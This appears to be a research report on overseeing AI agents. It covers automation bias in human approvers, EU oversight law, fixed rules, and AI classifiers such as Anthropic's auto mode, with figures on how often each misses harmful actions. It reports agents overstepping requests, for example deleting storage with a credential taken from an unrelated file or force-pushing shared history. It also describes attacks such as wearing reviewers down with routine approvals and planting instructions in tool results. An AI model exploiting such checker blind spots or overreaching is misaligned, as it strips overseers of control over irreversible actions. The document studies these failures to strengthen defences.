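In the same announcement, the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, which the average reviewer in the experiment did not do.

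### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request a person reviews that day.

The classic experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had a very reliable computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Students also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted, although they had learned in training that the gauges were always right.

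A person approving an agent's action is in a weaker position than those students. The request is itself the machine's suggestion, and the person often has no independent information to show when it is wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software, the intended users of everyday agents for email and travel. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3 per cent of those seven. Going beyond the request isn't always harmful, and 30 of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, the kind of unrequested action that approval is supposed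 to catch.

Better explanations are at most a partial remedy. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster, but also made them more confident when they were wrong. Hossain and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that explanations can make people rely on a machine too much unless they make its claims easier to verify. Their design therefore links each statement to the recorded events behind it and marks any missing evidence as missing. They have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when the statement itself is wrong, and they say that study is needed next.

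An attacker can exploit both weaknesses. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. If the testers' figures held in real work, an attacker who waited for fifty routine approvals before submitting a dangerous command would cut the chance of a refusal from about one in six to one in twenty.

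The miss rates in the three studies differ widely: 86.4 per cent for the testers, 55.0 per cent for the volunteers who saw the shortest request, and 40.3 per cent for Yan's participants. The commands and the people differed too, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the volunteers and Yan's participants only had to judge requests, more than a third of which were improper, while the testers were writing code and received one bad request in a whole session. Most people who supervise agents work like the testers, and they probably receive bad requests even less often.

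### Asking less often, and approving whole plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. An earlier Anthropic article put approval of single actions at 93 per cent. The plans come from Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out everything it intends to do and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before any of it happens. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

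Many users also avoid individual approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. This fits the earlier finding that automatic approval grows with experience. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which spared the users who chose it hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns toolmakers against interpreting such habits as trust, since someone who clicks "allow" all day may be tired or in a hurry.

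The figures are consistent with the idea that people read plans but ignore single requests, and that agents should therefore ask once, about the plan, but they fall well short of proving it. A 97 per cent approval rate need not mean carelessness, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a wrong reading of the task or a dislike of the method. And users who turn on Plan Mode have already decided that they want to review something. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a set of plans and counting how many people caught it, as Anthropic did with single commands.

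A plan also can't cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. A plan for the PocketOS agent's task would not have mentioned deleting storage, so Crane could have read every line and approved it. A plan would also miss the problem in the invoice scenario, because the planted instructions reach the agent after the work has begun. Approving a plan tells the agent what the user wants, but it doesn't establish that a particular irreversible action proposed later is safe.

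Asking less often may not help by itself either. In Yan's second group, of 44 people, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed 8 of the 18 and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Although most of the requests they saw deserved a refusal, these participants approved 46.1 per cent of the seven, slightly more than the people who were asked about all 18 actions.

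A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. They then received about 11 requests each and approved 66.8 per cent of the improper actions put to them. The share of the agent's overreach that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. Yan recruited extra people for the third group alone, so that comparison is not fully randomised. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

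A session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so Yan's results are weak evidence about someone who faces hundreds of requests a day. They do suggest that a person who gets fewer requests won't automatically read them more carefully. The fuller request in Hossain and colleagues' experiment produced a larger change than any reduction in the number of requests did in Yan's.

Most of the companies involved favour asking for approval of only some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness when the US government consulted them. It also reports that Microsoft argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world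 consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

For the water company, this would mean approving the week's plan on Monday and then approving each irreversible action separately, with a full request, when the agent proposes it. If about 8 actions in 1,000 are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, an operator would answer 8 requests instead of 1,000 and might never reach the fiftieth. That would remove most of the fatigue but not the automation bias. An operator who caught 17 per cent of harmful actions, the testers' best rate, would still miss five out of six.

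### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These are systems with certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and systems covered by Annex I, which are AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that controls the pressure in a town's water supply may well be high-risk, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably is not.

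The oversight rule is Article 14, and the current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
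- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This covers much of what an approver needs, including the power to refuse, but it does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The oversight has to match the system's risks and autonomy. For some systems, a person who monitors and can intervene would be enough, but intervention would come too late for an action like the PocketOS deletion.

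Article 14 does require confirmation in advance for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement is similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can do a great deal of harm.

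None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III systems had been due to apply on 2 August 2026.

| From | Article 14 applies to |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Annex III systems, including remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

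Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 law did not change the wording of Article 14, according to the copy of the amendments published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a new clause allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some products under Annex I, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

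It remains unclear when oversight counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes two open challenges, setting a standard for effectiveness and judging whether overseers recognise automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of harmful actions that a human overseer must catch. Anthropic's testers could refuse any request, but 910 of the 1,053 approved a dangerous command.

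## Using fixed rules and AI models as checkers

Software can do the checking too. A fixed rule is a condition that someone writes before the agent starts work, and a program applies it the same way every time. An AI checker reads each proposed action, usually along with the user's request, and decides whether to allow it. The classifier that did much better than the 1,053 testers is an AI checker.

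Fixed rules come in a few common forms.

- An allow-list names the actions that may run without further checks. The program blocks everything else or passes it to another checker.
- A hard limit sets a number that no action may exceed, such as 5,000 euros for a payment.
- An interlock makes an action depend on the measured state of the system. The drain valve on tank 4 might stay locked unless a sensor shows that tank 5 is at least half full.

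A rule takes almost no resources to apply, works the same way however often it is used, and can be tested on thousands of past actions before staff rely on it. Its errors come from the person who wrote it. If the water company's allow-list lets the agent open any valve, the agent may open the one that empties into the river. An interlock is less prone to this problem because it uses a measurement from the real system instead of the agent's request, but it fails if the sensor fails.

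### One payment, four amounts

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well several systems tell a necessary action from similar but wrong ones. In one task, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, so the agent must change one standing order. An allow-list of tools has to include the one that changes standing orders, but that tool can also set the rent to 12,000. The researchers offered each system the correct change and three wrong amounts: 12,000 entered as text, zero, and 0.01.

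| System | How it decides | Correct amount | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | a model writes an allow-list for the task and updates it | allowed | allowed all three |
| AC4A (using Claude Sonnet 5) | a model writes a policy once, from the user's request | allowed | allowed all three |
| AC4A (using Claude Haiku 4.5) | the same | blocked | blocked all three |
| CaMeL | a program tracks where each value came from | blocked | blocked all three |
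| Permission Assistant | a model judges each call | allowed | blocked all three |
| Auto mode | a model judges each call | allowed | blocked the two it received |

The systems that set their rules before the call gave all four amounts the same answer. The two models that judged the call itself gave answers that varied with the amount, but neither had received the landlord's notice, so they probably went by what looked plausible and might have approved a wrong amount of 1,250.

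A person who knows the business could have written a better rule than the models did. "No standing order may change by more than 10 per cent without approval" gets all four amounts right, because the genuine increase is 9 per cent. It would also stop a genuine increase of 12 per cent until somebody approved it by hand.

Across 97 tasks, Sharma and colleagues measured how much each system would have allowed beyond what the task needed. They weighted the result by harm, so an irreversible action affecting money or another person counted 27 times as much as a reversible read. Two systems scored almost the same, but the agent finished 37 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks under one than under the other, so a stricter check isn't necessarily less useful. The scores also shifted when the researchers asked the same questions again, a problem that hand-written limits don't have.

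### Code that the checker never reads

A model that judges each action can still lack information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one project it deletes only the build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. A checker that reads only the command has to give the same answer in both projects.

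Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this sort and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command but different code inside the tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which carelessly following an ordinary request leaks a credential, deletes data or weakens a security control. The agent ran each task once with each checker.

| Checker | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-code tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
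|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE: fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard: a model that applies a written policy | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper: a model that also gets a report of the command's effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the auto mode row, Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's program with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the test is more of the design than of the product that Anthropic's customers use. Another caveat is that Caper is the researchers' own system.

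Stricter checking did not solve the problem. When Caper's model read the whole conversation but got no report of the command's effects, harm on the hidden-code tasks fell to 17.6 per cent, but the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions. When it also got that report, produced by first running the command in a sealed copy, both figures were low.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode applies fixed rules before it uses a model as a checker. When the agent in Claude Code proposes an action, the program goes through these steps.

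1. Allow rules. The program lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user has put on an allow-list. It sets aside any user rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits inside the project. The program also allows these without a further check, because developers can review and reverse them with version control, the software that records every change to a project's files.
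3. Fast filter. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier first gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. Reasoning stage. If the fast filter flags an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. Refusal. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and asks the user. If no user is there to ask, it ends the session.

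The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent can produce a persuasive but false one, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action. It withholds the tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent if something looks like an attack.

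Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the explanations and results, which made it worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses but made it block things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. The classifier also doesn't receive the contents of scripts that were already in the project, although it does receive any code the agent wrote during the session.

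The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, using credentials or code that the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The PocketOS deletion, which used a token from an unrelated file, appears to match at least two of these rules. The instructions allow some exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a whole batch of them.

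### The March 2026 results

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. It tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
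|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can allow a flagged action but can't block one the filter let through. As a result, it cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 on 10,000 ordinary actions but raises misses from three or four to about nine on the 52 overreaching actions.

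Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful and each false alarm costs $20. By the earlier cost formula, the reasoning stage then saves about $1.60 per action in false alarms, but it lets through an extra 10 per cent of harmful actions, which costs about 0.1 per cent of the amount at stake. The savings and losses are equal when about $1,500 is at stake. Above that, a company does better to treat the fast filter's block as final until a person has looked at the action. The break-even amount is lower if a false alarm only makes the agent retry, as Anthropic says is usually the case.

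The 17 per cent figure comes from nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The request was related to the action but didn't cover overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as standing permission.

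A checker can recognise danger more easily than consent, because danger mostly shows in the command. To judge consent, it has to decide whether an earlier sentence, which the user wrote without this command in mind, covers the command. Anthropic tried to correct errors in this judgment by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

Auto mode's reliance on consent also limits what it can protect against. When Sharma and colleagues put the proposed calls into the user's own message, auto mode allowed every one. That is consistent with a design that treats the user's request as permission, but it means the check offers little help when the user asks for the wrong thing, as the Railway customer did by picking the wrong volume by hand.

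### AmPermBench: 81 per cent missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode only on whether the user had consented to an action. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. A typical prompt asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also has other jobs with nearly the same name. For each prompt, a fixed policy lists which targets the user has authorised.

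The researchers ran the prompts in isolated test environments in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed (miss rate) | Safe | Safe and blocked (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
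| 93 file edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |

The classifier never checked the 93 edits, because auto mode allows edits inside the project at step 2. That rule is based on the assumption that a project folder holds source code, which version control can restore. In the benchmark, the folder also held files that recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored objects, so editing one of them changed the system itself. The fixed rule caused these 51 misses. The water company would have the same gap if it kept its live valve settings in the folder where its agent works. It could close the gap by moving the settings or removing the exemption for those files.

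Coverage explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it did receive. The rest comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so each was obvious enough for a person to notice. AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and it counts any action on the wrong target as unsafe, even on a development system where little is at stake. Telling the targets apart often requires knowing who owns them, and the classifier does not receive the tool results that would show this.

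The errors fit that explanation. The classifier missed 74.7 per cent of unsafe actions on high-impact systems, compared with 88.1 per cent on low-impact ones, but it also blocked 34.8 per cent of safe actions on high-impact systems, compared with 9.2 per cent on low-impact ones. It was more cautious when the stakes were higher, but not much better at telling which targets the user had meant.

Ji and colleagues say their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's, and neither figure estimates the miss rate in a particular company. More than half of the actions in AmPermBench were unsafe, a share too high for any system in real use. The agent ran each prompt once, and another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would move the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 points. A company whose people tend to give vague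 instructions on systems where similar objects belong to different owners can expect a miss rate well above 17 per cent.

The check made little difference to the final results on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of them safely in auto mode and 29.7 per cent with all approvals switched off.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic described a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the system it protects, such as whether a code repository is public and what unsaved work it contains.

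Apollo tested again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never received. On these, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The result on the unseen attacks is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the ones it had been given. (In a separate outside test, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded.)

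This doesn't show that the consent problem has shrunk, because Apollo's attacks were malicious by design, whereas the 52 actions from March came from an agent that was trying to help and went too far. Anthropic gave no new miss rate for those 52 actions. In August it wrote that auto mode sends each tool call to the classifier, but did not say whether it had ended the exemption for file edits.

Some of the other changes concern consent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository, so that it can compare the user's request with what would be lost. Anthropic also introduced "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has said. Sending code or secrets to an outside service is one, and a company can add its own. With a hard deny, the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented,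 which is where it makes most of its mistakes. The drawback is that a user with a legitimate reason for the action has to run it by hand or leave auto mode.

The check is now used more widely. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, start in auto mode on every plan. A project's settings file can't turn auto mode on.

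### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence of how much harm the classifier prevents.

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 is serious harm to a live system, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The percentages count harm graded 7 or higher, and Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity it tested.

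Users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who follow this advice add work that could cause level 7 harm to the manual group. A student writing a game in auto mode could hardly cause harm that severe. Some of the gap between the groups would therefore exist even if the classifier did nothing.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the percentages would be 6.3 and 2.4, as published, even though the two modes had done equal harm. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode or how many there were in total.

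Serious harm therefore gets past both kinds of check in real use, but the data can't establish how much of the difference is due to auto mode. Counting harm per thousand sessions would correct for one mode being used more than the other. To address the problem of users choosing their own mode, Anthropic could compare the same customers before and after 14 August, when the company itself switched the default.

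### Looking for evidence against an action

Most of the checkers described so far search the action and the conversation for a reason to block. A checker can also be allowed to look things up. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that it also matters what the checker looks for, because a wrong action often passes every test of whether it is right. In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation, and both are correct. But one guest had cancelled by message, and a search for supporting facts would not lead the agent to that message.

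The BlackSwan method is named after Karl Popper's example that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Before each action that would change something, the agent goes through these steps.

1. Expect. The agent writes down what the action should achieve, such as charging each person who attended an equal share.
2. Suspect. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each to a part of the code it is about to run. One might be that the list of names includes somebody who didn't come.
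3. Test. It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using only actions that change nothing, and marks the suspicion as true, false or deferred. If any is true, it withholds the action and drafts a new one.

The agent has to finalize its list of suspicions before it starts looking. Otherwise, the researchers argue, it would tend to raise only the doubts it expects to settle easily. Scientists register their hypotheses before collecting data for a similar reason.

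Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across nine simulated apps, such as messaging and payments. The table gives the share of tasks in the harder 417-task set that the agent completed correctly using the model Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | Model reasons at length first | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, which looks for evidence that supports the action | 63.5% | 55.0% |
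| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The researchers had to rebuild ACCORD from its description, but BlackSwan is still well ahead of the 69.8 per cent that ACCORD's creators report. BlackSwan also beat both alternatives on AppWorld with three other models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised the success rate from 38.1 to 50.8 per cent. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the rise from 98.8 to 99.5 per cent shows little because the agent rarely failed without a check.

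A further experiment tested the method's two ideas separately, looking for faults and fixing a written list in advance. The agent completed 81.6 per cent of the tasks with a list of suspicions and 76.0 per cent with a list of what had to be true. Without a list fixed in advance, it completed 72.7 per cent when looking for faults and 72.6 per cent when looking for support. An instruction to "be critical" therefore seems to add almost nothing unless the checker has to commit to particular doubts. Part of the benefit may come from looking in more places. In 53.1 per cent of the tasks that ACCORD failed, its checks never consulted the app where the error lay, compared with 11.3 per cent for BlackSwan.

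These results measure task completion and don't translate directly into a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. BlackSwan rejected 54.4 per cent of the actions it examined, against 8.4 per cent for ACCORD, and Oh and colleagues don't report how many of the rejections were correct. A high rejection rate is tolerable when the agent just drafts another version, but not when each rejection goes to a member of staff. On three of the four models, the method cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running without checks and completed between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many tasks.

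Two features need changing before a company uses the method for irreversible actions. First, a deferred suspicion, one that the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss, doesn't stop the action. This makes sense in a simulation, but if the water company's agent can't find out whether a backup exists, it should refer the deletion to a person. Second, the method can't settle what an ambiguous request means, because searching the apps won't show whether "clean up the PR" included overwriting history. The researchers suggest that the agent ask the user when the same suspicion keeps coming back.

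### Matching the check to the action

A fixed rule suits an action when someone can set a limit in advance and a program can check whether the action stays within it. An AI model suits an action that may or may not be acceptable depending on what the user asked for. Some actions need neither check, and others need more than both, as these examples from the water company show.

| Proposed action | Suitable check | Reason |
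|---|---|---|
| Read a pressure sensor | allow-list | it changes nothing |
| Pay an invoice for 7,000 euros | hard limit, then a person | the amount is in the request |
| Drain tank 4 while tank 5 is nearly empty | interlock | a sensor can measure the danger |
| Move old reports to another folder after a request to "tidy up" | model | it depends on what the user meant, and staff can undo it |
| Delete the only copy of old readings after the same request | model, then a person | a wrong guess about consent is permanent |
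| Run a maintenance script that a contractor wrote | rehearsal, then a model | the command doesn't show what the script does |

For actions on equipment, a validator that uses a digital twin can take the place of the rehearsal in the last row.

The order of the checks matters as much as which checks are used. Fokou recommends letting fixed rules decide most cases and keeping model judgement for those that need context, with both running where the agent can't alter them. A model that runs after the rules should be able to add a block but never lift one. If the interlock on tank 4 blocks draining, no argument for draining the tank today should override it, however good, and an operator who disagrees should have to go and look at tank 5.

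## Making the second check independent of the first

A company that doesn't want to rely on one check before an irreversible action can add a second. The water company might send each proposed deletion to a classifier and then to an operator, and let it run only if both allow it. A harmful deletion then gets through only when both miss it. How often that happens depends on how good each check is and whether they tend to miss the same actions.

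### The chance that both checks miss

If the classifier misses a fraction m1 of overreaching actions, the operator misses a fraction m2, and their misses are independent, then both miss a fraction m1·m2. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of overreaching actions in the March 2026 test. If the operator also missed 17 per cent, independently of the classifier, about 2.9 per cent would get past both.

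That product is correct only if the operator is equally likely to miss an action whether or not the classifier missed it. The general formula includes a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same actions. The formula can be derived in four steps.

1. For each harmful action, set M1 to 1 if the classifier misses it and to 0 if it catches it. Set M2 the same way for the operator. The average of M1 is m1 and its variance is m1(1−m1), and likewise for M2.
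2. M1·M2 equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.
3. The covariance of M1 and M2 is the average of M1·M2 minus m1·m2.
4. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by √(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2)).

Solving for the joint miss rate gives:

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

With both miss rates at 17 per cent, the square root is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141.

| ρ | Harmful actions that pass both checks | Share of the classifier's misses that the operator catches |
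|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 0% |

The operator catches 83 per cent of all harmful actions in every row, but at ρ = 0.5 it catches fewer than half of those the classifier let through, which are the only ones that still need catching.

Two checks can make correlated errors even if neither influences the other, because some harmful actions are harder for both to catch. Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious and each check misses 4 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each check misses 30 per cent of them. Each check then misses 17 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both checks miss 4.6 per cent of all harmful actions, compared with 2.9 per cent if their errors were independent overall.

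The second check also adds false alarms, since either check can now block a harmless action. Two independent checks that each wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless actions together block 9.75 per cent. The total is lower if their false alarms fall on the same actions, so similar checks block fewer harmless actions but also catch fewer harmful ones.

### A person behind the classifier

The experiment by Anthropic in which a classifier judged the same dangerous commands as 1,053 testers supplies real counts for the formula.

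| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks missed 11.0 and 86.4 per cent of the commands. If the misses had been independent, 9.5 per cent of the commands would have passed both checks. The actual share was 10.4 per cent, which gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.09.

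The misses are therefore nearly uncorrelated, yet adding the person barely helps. The classifier alone let through 116 dangerous commands, and the classifier and a tester together would have let through 110. Even a fully independent tester would have caught only about 16 of the 116, because testers catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

The low correlation also makes the pair look better than it was. A joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two checks' miss rates, and these were so far apart that ρ could not have risen above 0.14. The testers blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it let through. That last figure comes from six commands, so the true share could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. When two checks differ this much in quality, the share of one check's misses that the other catches is more informative than ρ.

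In the earlier cost example, a check that caught half of all harmful actions was worth its cost once about $1,800 was at stake. A tester placed behind the classifier catches only 6 more of 1,053 commands, so at the same cost it is worth using only when at least about $158,000 is at stake.

A skilled checker can do better even if its misses correlate with the classifier's. Suppose the company instead adds a checker that misses 17 per cent, with a ρ of 0.5 between its misses and the classifier's. The joint miss rate falls from 11.0 to about 7.8 per cent, which is lower than a fully independent tester would achieve. A second checker should be chosen first for its low miss rate, measured on the kind of action it will judge, and then for its independence.

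### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two AI models from different companies may both be skilled checkers but still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random picking.

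Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs in which both models were accurate. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

Kim and colleagues then had one model grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. It overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI checker that works out what the agent should have done and compares that with the agent's proposal will likewise approve a wrong action whenever it makes the same mistake as the agent.

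Three papers from 2026 measure ρ itself, on panels of AI judges. In the main test in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one company) decided how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* covers 21 judges that checked labels for products in online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers ten that picked the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these correlations, again with both miss rates at 17 per cent.

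| Judges compared | ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (for comparison) | 0 | 2.9% |
| Different models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.24 | 6.3% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 7.7% |
| One model trained twice with different random seeds (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.36 to 0.39 | 8.0% to 8.4% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 8.4% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 10.4% |

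Changing to another family in *SynthAVE* would cut the joint miss rate from 10.4 to 7.7 per cent, which is a useful gain but only about a third of the reduction needed to reach 2.9 per cent.

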